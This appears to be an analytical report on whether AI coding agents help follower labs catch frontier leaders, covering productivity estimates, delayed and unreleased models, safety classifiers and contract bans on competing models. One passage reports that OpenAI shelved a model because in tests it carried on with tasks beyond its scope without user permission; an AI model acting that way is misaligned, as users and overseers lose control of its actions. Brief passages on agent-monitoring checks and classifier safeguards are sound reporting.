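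AI tools can also increase coding output without much effect on later stages of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. For a lab, the equivalent of a download might be an idea that works when tested at full scale and goes into the next model. A large increase in code could produce a much smaller increase in such ideas.

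Cunningham and colleagues report from the labs' system cards that, in direct tests of research skills, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. They caution that such test problems differ from the real work of training a model. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found that AI has weaknesses in both choosing and carrying out research ideas.

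### From output per person to research pace

None of these studies measured how fast a lab finds improvements, but economists have a rough way to estimate it from researchers' output. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues use the rule that if a lab spends its money efficiently, each input matters in proportion to its share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so a 1% increase in researchers' output would raise total research effort by about a third of 1%. If output per researcher is multiplied by *m*, and the pace of research follows total effort, research speeds up by a factor of about the cube root of *m*.

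| Estimate | Output per person | Research pace | Extra progress in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, lowest method | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.5 months |
| He and colleagues, main estimate | 1.46 | 1.13 | 1.6 months |
| He and colleagues, after nine months of use | 1.99 | 1.26 | 3.1 months |
| Anthropic, median answer in its poll | 4 | 1.59 | 7 months |

The studies do not report the figures in the last two columns, which are calculated from their results. The method is less reliable for large changes, because the spending shares would change too, and one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive. If they are poor substitutes, the true figures are lower. The figures could be higher if agents also reduce the computing power that experiments need, for example by making the code more efficient. Still, the table helps to explain how staff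 can report a fourfold gain while the pace of the company's research does not double. Under this rule, doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain in output per person, and an uplift of 3, like the leader's in the earlier example, would take a 27-fold gain.

Lead amplification also depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues study when progress would keep accelerating even if a lab added no people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In the loop they examine, more capable AI raises research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, which makes the next AI more capable. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

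The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of AI ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the economists assume that the two rise in step. To keep the loop going, 6.5 points must therefore also multiply research effort by 2.7, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, the economists estimate that each point has raised it by only around 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 6.5 points multiply research effort by about 1.8, and the acceleration fades unless the lab keeps adding people or chips.

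The economists stress that this estimate is rough. If engineers overstate their speed-up, the true return is below 9%, but the return has also been rising lately. A return below the threshold is only partly reassuring for a follower, because a leader with better tools would still work somewhat faster each year even if the process never ran away. In practice, every leading lab also keeps adding people and chips.

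### What an outside customer can expect

Results on single tasks transfer best from leading labs to their customers. Anthropic's test of training code needs little beyond the model and the code, so a customer with a similar harness should get similar results if it can buy the same model.

The staff poll's results apply much less well to followers. The respondents work at the company that builds the tool, with colleagues who can fix it and systems designed around it. Mint reports that by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company automatically checks the agents' actions before they run. A follower would have to build most of this itself, and redesign its code review so that new code doesn't pile up waiting for reviewers.

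The developers in He and colleagues' study and in METR's trials were outside users of commercial tools, as a follower's staff would be, but their work was different. METR's developers mostly worked on large, mature projects that they already knew well. In He and colleagues' data, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A young lab's code is mostly recent, so its gain might be closer to 44%. However, He and colleagues regard their company as an unusually favorable case and its results as an upper bound on what is typical. Its engineers also wrote ordinary software and did not have to choose between experiments.

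They also used the tools fairly lightly by the standards of a leading lab. The company's spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, up from $42 in July 2025. The median researcher at OpenAI was using $600 or more a day, which is about fifteen times as much over a working month. Heavier use might increase the gain, but more slowly than it increases spending. The company's spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

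Even by the low estimates, the tools are worth buying. Suppose a follower has 500 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year. At the software company's rate of spending, Claude Code would cost it about $5 million a year. A 14% gain in output would be like having 70 more researchers, who would cost $35 million, and a 46% gain would be like having 230 more, who would cost $115 million. At the median spending in OpenAI's research organisation, the bill would be $75 million, and the tool would have to raise output by 30% to pay for itself. Some use is clearly worth the money, so a follower has to decide how heavily to use the tools.

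The tools' effect on the race is harder to estimate. According to the table's figures from outside customers, buying them adds between two weeks and three months of progress a year, which helps a lab that is six months behind but would not close the gap by itself. Much of the gain came only after months of use, so a follower that buys late or has to keep changing tools could get less. These figures end in April 2026, and the tools have improved since. If outside customers reached an eightfold gain in output per person, buying the tools would add twelve months of progress a year, and a follower without access would find it very hard to make that up another way.

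## The tools on sale and the tools used inside the leading labs

Anthropic's staff poll and the studies of outside customers also covered people with different tools. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody outside the company could use at the time. The difference between the tools a lab uses itself and those it sells at the same time is its internal-external gap. Parity, the second of the five claims, holds only to the extent that this gap is small.

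A leading lab's staff can have better tools than its customers for several reasons. The lab can release a model late or never. It can sell a model with safeguards that do not apply to its own staff, or at a price that stops customers from using it as heavily as the staff do. Its researchers also have internal harnesses, data and experience that the lab does not sell.

### Models that customers get late

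Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic was testing Mythos, after a data leak revealed the model. In a leaked draft announcement, Anthropic called it far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and planned to offer it first to organisations that defend computer systems. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, and in June it put a general version, Claude Fable 5, on sale. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* estimates that the general release came more than two months after training ended. The estimate counts from the first release of Mythos, which the article concedes is an imperfect way to date the end of training. Since the staff poll took place in March, a follower waited between two and three months for something Anthropic's researchers already had.

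During the wait, Anthropic kept updating its weaker line. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concluded that the new model was no more capable than the best one the company already had. Customers who bought the newest Claude that week got a weaker model than the one Anthropic's own researchers were using.

Sometimes a government causes the delay. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it began with a limited preview for trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. Alberto, in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, quotes the company's plan to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks". Followers that were not trusted partners had to wait, even though OpenAI wanted to sell.

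The delay between staff use and release to customers may have been shorter for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at API prices, rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that staff had gained access to Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. That would make the delay about six weeks. But from 7 August OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure research environments, which should have made everyday use harder, so something else may explain part of the rise.

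### Models that never go on sale

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Its staff use this model "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release. This is a plausible reason to keep a model internal, since preparing one for the public takes extra work. Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

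Anthropic scored Model 2 about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on its own index of capability, with wide error bars. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, thezvi calculates that this is about a month of progress. The difference was larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, with Model 2 at 62.8% and Mythos 5 at 50.3%. Mythos 5 scored lower on this test than the earlier Mythos Preview, which had 54.8%, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but twelve points are harder to dismiss. thezvi suspects that Anthropic left out general skills that Model 2 didn't need for internal work. If so, the index understates what a follower is missing, since a follower would use the model for the same kind of work.

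Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on Epoch AI's index had raised research effort by about 9%. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same, Model 2 gives Anthropic's staff roughly 14% more research effort than Mythos 5 would. Anthropic also says it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Outsiders, who have no access to the model, would find a widening gap even harder to detect.

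Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference because, in tests, the model had carried on with tasks beyond its scope without the user's permission. OpenAI shelved the release for the time being but kept the model as a line of research. A model that oversteps its instructions is also awkward to use internally, so it's unclear how much OpenAI's researchers gained from having it. Unreleased models can still do valuable work. In October 2026, OpenAI published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* 722 manuscripts by a model it had not put on sale.

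Even when a lab never releases a particular model, its customers' disadvantage lasts only until the lab sells something at least as good. For a follower, an unreleased model is therefore like one released late, on an uncertain date.

| Model | In the lab's hands | On general sale | Wait for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | Two to three months |
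| GPT-6 Astra | Perhaps in wide use by late July 2026 | Early September 2026 | About six weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By mid-July 2026 | No plans to release | Until a later model matches it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | Shelved | About seven weeks, if GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, nearly four months after the period the Risk Report covers. If Model 2 was only about a month ahead, customers have probably caught up with it by now. But Anthropic's staff have had the same four months to build something newer.

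### One model, two sets of rules

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, at the same price, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes for those two fields, so most follower labs would get Fable.

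The safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, the weaker Opus 4.8 handled any request that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and users were told of the switch. More than 95% of sessions had no such switch in Anthropic's early data, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

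An average over all customers could be misleading for a follower. Engineers who secure a computing cluster or build sealed environments for training agents write a good deal of code that resembles security work. Anthropic also limits some help with building large AI models, which affects follower labs more directly than the other categories do. But Anthropic says the classifiers have become less intrusive, with Fable 5.2 blocking about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

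Anthropic also shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, as a defence against distillation, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The missing detail probably matters little when an agent succeeds, but when one has spent a day on the wrong approach, an engineer who can read its full reasoning has a better chance of finding where it went wrong.

The labs do not have to apply the same limits to themselves. Anthropic's infrastructure has an internal setting that turns off the classifiers for biological weapons. This became public because the company had mistakenly left those classifiers off for contractors who rate its models' answers. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models over eleven months before Anthropic noticed. The incident matters mainly for safety, but it also shows that these filters are separate from the model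 and that its owner can turn them off for chosen users.

Leading labs also restrict their own researchers' use of their models, sometimes severely. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power that its researchers devoted to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2%, though a shift to other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Such restrictions narrow the gap between internal and commercial tools a little, because the leader's researchers cannot make full use of their best model either.

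### Volume and the systems around the model

A subscription allows far less use than a leading lab's researchers get. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a single 36-hour research run inside a lab takes about 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while a customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same 36 hours.

A follower can buy the rest through the API, where Parekh prices the lab's run at about $1,250. Running such jobs back to back for a year would cost about $300,000. Running 30,000 at once, the number of agents Anthropic runs simultaneously on its main internal platform, would cost about $9 billion a year. That is almost certainly too high. Anthropic's agents may not all work that hard, and Parekh's price comes to $40 per million tokens, the rate Anthropic charges for text that Fable 5.2 writes. Much of what an agent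 processes is text it has already read, which costs only $0.20 per million tokens. But even at a tenth of the estimate, a follower would pay $900 million a year.

Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running models could reinforce each other. A lab that has a better model two months early and can afford to run it thousands of times learns more in those two months than a lab that tries it on a few problems. However, prices have been falling. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Customers can also buy speed, paying double for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast.

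The software around the model is harder to buy than the model itself. The basic loop of a coding agent is well known, but running tens of thousands of agents at once takes much more software. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's automatic check on its agents went through more than a billion decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, any of which might have damaged an experiment or done something worse. A follower running agents on this scale has to build a similar system or accept the accidents.

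Anthropic can also use its models in ways its customers may not. Its staff use Model 2 to generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), while its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. There is no good estimate of how much these advantages speed up research, but unlike the release delay, they would remain even if every model went on sale the day it was finished.

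### What a delay costs in capability

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview at least 16. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 the horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before that.

If the horizon doubles every *T* months, and customers get each model *d* months late, the staff's agents can handle tasks longer than the customers' by a factor of

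2^(*d*/*T*).

If customers get a model two months after the leader's own researchers do, and the length of job an agent can handle doubles every four months, the researchers' agents can handle jobs longer by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4. When the researchers can give an agent a job that would take a person 14 hours, customers can give theirs a job of about 10 hours.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
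|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The same delay in getting new tools puts a follower further behind when progress is faster. At the old pace, when customers waited six months, the staff's tools could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the customers' tools could. At the present pace, a wait of a little over three months produces the same gap.

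The formula assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in steps. If a lab finishes a model every four months, each with twice the horizon of the last, and starts selling each one two months later, its customers alternate between two months with the same model as its staff and two months with a model that has half the horizon. The geometric mean of the gap is still a factor of 1.4. The formula also assumes that the version on sale and the customer's harness are as good as the internal ones, so weaker harnesses or stricter safeguards would add to the gap.

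The evidence for the trend is weakest for the newest models. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and Anthropic quotes METR's description of Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what METR can measure. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 1.3 times that of Opus 4.6, which is compatible with the factor of 1.4 in the calculation but also with a factor of 3. For models released since then, the four-month doubling is an extrapolation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that tasks of several weeks could come within range in 2027 if the trend holds. With a two-month delay, customers' agents could then manage a little under three weeks of work when the staff's could manage four.

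A follower can still use its agent on work that is too long for the agent to do in one go. An engineer can split a 14-hour job into two seven-hour jobs and check the result in between. This takes some of the engineer's time, but leaders' agents need human help too. OpenAI's researchers have to step in on most of the longer tasks that their agents complete. A 1.4-fold difference in task length therefore probably means a much smaller difference in research pace at present. The difference in task length would matter more to a lab whose agents did nearly all the work.

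### Whether the leaders will stop selling their best models

So far the delays have lasted weeks or months. In April 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that they would become permanent, with the strongest models available only to the companies that make them and smaller, distilled versions for everyone else. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which reported the prediction, notes that Casado sits on the board of Cursor, an Anthropic customer whose code editor competes with Claude Code. His board seat gives him a good view of the problem but also an interest in raising alarm about it.

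*Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* ("Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling businesses their most advanced AI?"), by 龙, summarises a 17 August report by the technology news site The Information, which talked to researchers at the leading labs and developers who build on their models. Safety is one reason the two companies might stop. Both have warned that future models could have dangerous abilities in hacking or biological weapons. If a malicious user got past the safeguards of such a model, ending outside access could seem the safer choice.

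Distillation is another reason to keep a model off the market. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing it completely is basically impossible, so a lab that wanted to be certain nobody copied its best model would have to avoid selling access to it. The argument is weaker in practice, because a lab can make copying slower and more expensive, and may not need to prevent it altogether if it stays a few months ahead.

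PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* counts 13 industry-specific tools that Anthropic had introduced by June 2026, many of which compete with companies that build on its models. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may reserve its best technology for such products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July, argues that a lab with a long lead should sell its models at a high price, because nobody else can supply them. It adds that a lab with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and build products that rivals cannot match with older technology.

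This is nearly the opposite of what the race to automate research would suggest, where a lab far ahead has the most to gain from refusing to sell. The argument for withholding with a narrow lead is about profits from software, while the argument from the race is about research speed. One weakness of the first argument is that the products stay unmatched only until another lab sells a comparable model, which may be a matter of weeks.

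Withholding models would also be expensive. Selling them through the API brings Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars, which both companies need for chips. Anthropic's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. A company that led the market and shut out competitors in this way would also risk antitrust investigations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview in late July, saying of the technology that he wanted "to put that in everyone's hands". A chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public would probably say so anyway, but the commercial reasons behind the statement are real.

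Competition makes it even more costly for a lab to withhold its best models. Patience (2026) reported in *Patience on AI* in October that Meta had released a model that competes with those of the three leading American labs, and days later had given away the weights of another. He argues that open-weight models limit what the labs can charge even if few customers switch to them. But cheap alternatives could also weaken the case for selling the best models. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* suggests that developers are losing interest in the most advanced models. If so, a lab would give up less by keeping those models to itself.

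Seven months after Casado's prediction, the leading labs were still selling their models. In ten days in November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Google released three models in its Gemini 4 family and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 was better than nearly everything Anthropic had sold before, and it was cheaper than its predecessor. Restrictions have multiplied, but so far they have mostly determined who gets a model first and with which safeguards. Google, for example, first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers.

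The strongest evidence for the forecast is also the most recent. On 24 November, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared the companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Staff do not decide what goes on sale, and both companies had released new flagship models that month. But staff know the unreleased models better than any customer or investor does.

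According to Parekh, the debate inside the companies ranges from keeping future models for internal use only to not training new ones at all. If a leader trained stronger models and kept them to itself, the gap between its internal tools and those it sells to followers would grow with every improvement. If it stopped training new models, its customers would soon have everything its own researchers had except the systems built around the model.

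## Contract terms against building competing models

Followers can buy most of what the leaders sell, but the contracts often restrict how they may use it. A competing-model clause forbids customers from using a service to build rival models or products. Access, the third of the five claims, depends partly on what these clauses cover and what a seller can do when a customer breaks one.

### The wording

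Anthropic has one of the broadest clauses. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to API and business customers, forbid customers to access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms*, a page from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, and they were still on Anthropic's site in November 2026. Whether a customer breaks the clause depends on its purpose in using the service, not on what it does with a particular answer. Anthropic does not define "competing", and it says that "including" is not limiting, so the ban covers other products as well as models. Since Anthropic sells a chatbot, a coding agent and more than a dozen tools for particular industries, a literal reading would apply the ban to many ordinary software companies.

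In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use "Output" to develop AI models that compete with its products. Output is whatever the service returns in response to the customer's input, including code that Codex writes. Customers may still use Output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, if they keep those models to themselves, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The OpenAI consumer terms that took effect the same day contain a similar ban. The Codex section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, adds no rule about competing models, so the general ban applies to Codex.

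Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, prohibits customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". The company's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) was stricter and prohibited using those services to develop machine learning models of any kind.

An earlier version of the *Terms of Service* for xAI, which sells the Grok models, prohibited using the service to help develop anything similar or competitive. The company now trades as SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, instead prohibit using output to train any AI system, competing or not, unless the customer's order form allows it. Customers must also follow a separate acceptable use policy.

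These rules also apply to labs that buy access through a cloud company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's ban word for word in its terms for Claude.

### Five uses, read literally

The table gives the most natural literal reading of the four sellers' clauses for five things that a customer might do.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
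| A rival's engineer fixes a build script | Forbidden if the script serves a competing product | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| The same engineer writes pretraining code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| A rival benchmarks the model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed, but the results are confidential |
| A rival trains its model on the answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
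| A university builds an open model with the tool's help | Depends on whether the model competes | Depends on whether the model competes | Depends on whether the model competes | Forbidden if it trains on the answers |

A build script is the program that turns source code into software that runs. If an engineer at a follower lab asks an agent to repair the script for the lab's chatbot, Anthropic's clause applies because the engineer is using the service to build a competing product. The clause would not apply to repairing the script for the payroll system. Whether OpenAI's and Google's terms apply depends on whether repairing a script counts as developing a model, and it is not obvious which repairs would count, because most software at a lab contributes something to its models. The seller would also have trouble noticing such repairs, because build scripts look much alike across companies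 and only an email address or a folder name might identify the lab. To stop this kind of help, a seller would have to refuse service to the whole company.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Using Anthropic's or Google's tools to write pretraining code is close to the main thing their terms forbid. OpenAI's definition of output is not limited to answers used as training data, though a follower could argue that the clause is aimed at that use. SpaceXSI's clause is harder to apply, because a lab that runs a training program written by Grok is literally using output to train a model, but the clause more naturally refers to training data.

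Pretraining code is also easier to recognise, since few customers outside AI labs write software that splits the training of one model across thousands of chips. The contract determines how closely a seller may monitor customers' use. Google logs paid users' prompts and responses for a limited time, solely to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make legally required disclosures. Its ban on competing models is in the API terms, so it is unclear whether Google may search those logs for violations of the ban. SpaceXSI reserves the right to monitor use, but it keeps no record of requests beyond an hour for customers that choose its zero-retention option. Anthropic can ask customers to verify who they are and how they use the service.

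An engineer might avoid attention by paying for a personal subscription, but this is risky for the employer. Anthropic is not allowed to train its models on content from its business services and must treat that content as confidential. On consumer accounts, OpenAI may use content to develop and improve its services unless the user opts out. If the engineer forgets to opt out, a competitor could learn from the lab's training code.

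Benchmarking means scoring a model's answers to a fixed set of test questions. It can help a lab develop a competing model, even though the comparison itself builds neither product, because a lab that finds its model weak at debugging will probably train it on more debugging. OpenAI cited benchmarking in its defence when it lost access to Claude, but Anthropic's terms contain no exception for it. SpaceXSI classes performance information about its services as its own confidential information, so a customer who was free to test Grok could still break the contract by publishing the scores. Sellers can recognise well-known benchmarks because the questions are public, but a private test made from a lab's own past bugs looks like ordinary work.

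All four sellers forbid a rival lab to train its main model on their answers, but two gaps remain. First, OpenAI makes an exception for classifiers. Suppose a lab has a GPT model label a million web pages as useful or useless, trains a small private filter on the labels, and uses the filter to choose the text for its next large model. OpenAI permits the filter, but the lab has arguably used the output indirectly to develop a competing model. Second, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer posts a large collection of Claude's answers online and a lab that has no Anthropic account trains on them, the lab has not broken any agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic forbids its customers to support someone else's attempt, but that term binds only the customer. A seller can look for the unusually large and repetitive requests that training on outputs tends to require.

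A university that builds an open model has no special protection, because OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the same ban that applies to companies. A free model probably competes with a paid one if people who would have paid for the API download it instead, and probably does not if it is far weaker and students built it to study how training works. OpenAI's exception for classifiers covers only models that the customer does not distribute, so it does not help a university that wants to publish its classifier. SpaceXSI's clause would stop a student from training even a spam filter on Grok's answers. Universities are also much easier to catch than labs that keep their methods secret, because academic researchers publish their methods and often their data.

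### Contract and copyright

Copyright would protect the sellers better than a contract if they held it, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work, including people who never signed a contract. But Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer, and Google does not claim ownership of it. The output may not be protected by copyright anyway, since a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that American copyright protects only works with a human author.

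In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by copying summaries of legal points that its editors had written and using them to train a competing research tool. An appeal followed. A leader could not easily make the same copyright claim over text written by its model.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Peter Henderson, who works on AI and law at Princeton, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that AI developers' terms of use are weaker than they look. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had tried to enforce such terms by seeking damages or a court order. They think this is because a model's trained parameters and its answers are mostly not copyrightable, so the developer has little to license. A contract claim may then fail too, because US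 federal law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. They expect clauses against competition to do worse in court than clauses against harmful use.

Courts have disagreed about whether copyright law overrides such contract terms. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the parties to it. In May 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that copied and sold public posts from the social network. The judge objected that X was trying to control the copying of material in which it held no copyright. OpenAI similarly wants to control the use of text that belongs to its customers, but those customers, unlike most people who copy a public web page, have signed up and paid. Anthropic and Google probably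 have a stronger position, because they restrict the purposes for which customers may access their services, and copyright gives nobody the right to do that.

California law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's American contracts, could also make these terms harder to enforce. A state statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful trade or business. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that, for agreements between companies, judges should ask whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps. A ban on copying a model would probably pass that test, but a ban on any customer building anything that competes with a company as large as Anthropic would be harder to defend. Courts also often read an unclear term against the company that drafted it, but Anthropic's customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter.

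### Why sellers end access instead of suing

A seller that won in court might not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, with no exception for the competing-model clause. The follower with 500 researchers that spends $75 million a year on agents would owe at most $75 million in damages. To recover even that, Anthropic would have to prove a loss other than lost profit, which is the most obvious loss from a better rival model.

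OpenAI and SpaceXSI leave themselves more room to claim damages. OpenAI can seek lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, but its damages are capped at twelve months' payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. SpaceXSI makes similar exceptions for wilful misconduct. California's Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a plain breach of contract. The case involved a manufacturer accused of copying a company's barbecue sauce. Anthropic's cap would therefore probably hold if it sued only for breach of contract.

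The seller would have difficulty proving the size of its loss under any of these contracts. It would have to separate the effect of its tool from the effects of the follower's own chips, data and staff, and the studies of outside customers suggest that the tool might add a few weeks or months of progress a year.

The process is also slow. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for informal settlement before either side can take a dispute to a private arbitrator, and OpenAI's allow 60. Arbitrators seldom publish their decisions, so even several disputes might do little to clarify the law. Both companies can ask a court to order a customer to stop misusing the service, but they can stop the misuse themselves by closing the account. An order forbidding a follower to sell the model it had built would be much more useful, but to get one, the company would need to persuade a judge that its tool had made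 the model possible.

Closing an account takes much less proof. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the clause, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Both Anthropic and SpaceXSI may also end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI normally gives customers at least two business days to fix a breach before suspending them, but it can block particular requests without warning.

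OpenAI's customers had somewhat better protection under the May 2025 agreement. OpenAI could suspend a customer that had violated the agreement, sometimes without notice, but it could terminate the agreement only if the customer became insolvent, closed down or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. A follower with a one-year order could expect to keep its access for the year if it followed the rules. If OpenAI did terminate because of a breach, the follower immediately owed any promised spending it had not yet paid.

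Followers can try to negotiate better terms. SpaceXSI can permit training on its output in an order form, and OpenAI gives a signed order form priority over its standard agreement. A large lab could ask for a written exception for ordinary engineering work and a longer notice period. The leader has little reason to agree unless it needs the revenue or has close competitors. Without such an agreement, a follower's research depends on a supplier that can end the contract within a month. The follower may be able to keep some of the software after that. OpenAI requires customers to delete software it has licensed to them when the agreement ends, but it lets open-source licences override some of its terms, and Codex CLI is open source.

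### Refusing to supply a rival

A follower that lost its access might turn to competition law. It would argue that a dominant supplier that sells a tool to everyone except potential challengers is protecting its position by contract instead of by making a better product. The leader would reply that a firm may choose its customers, and that it paid to develop the tool and would have less reason to build the next one if it had to help rivals overtake it.

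American law mostly favors the leader. Since 1919 the Supreme Court has recognized that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it tickets even at full price. The Court narrowed this exception in *Trinko* (2004). A follower that had paid the list price for years before being refused could argue that its history is similar. The leader could answer that it was protecting its research, not giving up profit merely to hurt a rival. But the follower would first have to show that the leader has monopoly power, which is hard when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release flagship models within ten days of one another.

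Anthropic sells to banks and software companies on the condition that they do not use the service to build a competitor. The argument against this clause is stronger than the one against refusing to sell, because courts can be less tolerant of conditions than of simple refusals. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The comparison is imperfect because the AI companies let customers buy from their rivals, so a bank can use both Claude and GPT. But if every strong supplier has a similar clause, a customer that wants to become a competitor cannot avoid the condition by switching, though American law does not normally treat similar terms as illegal unless the companies agreed on them.

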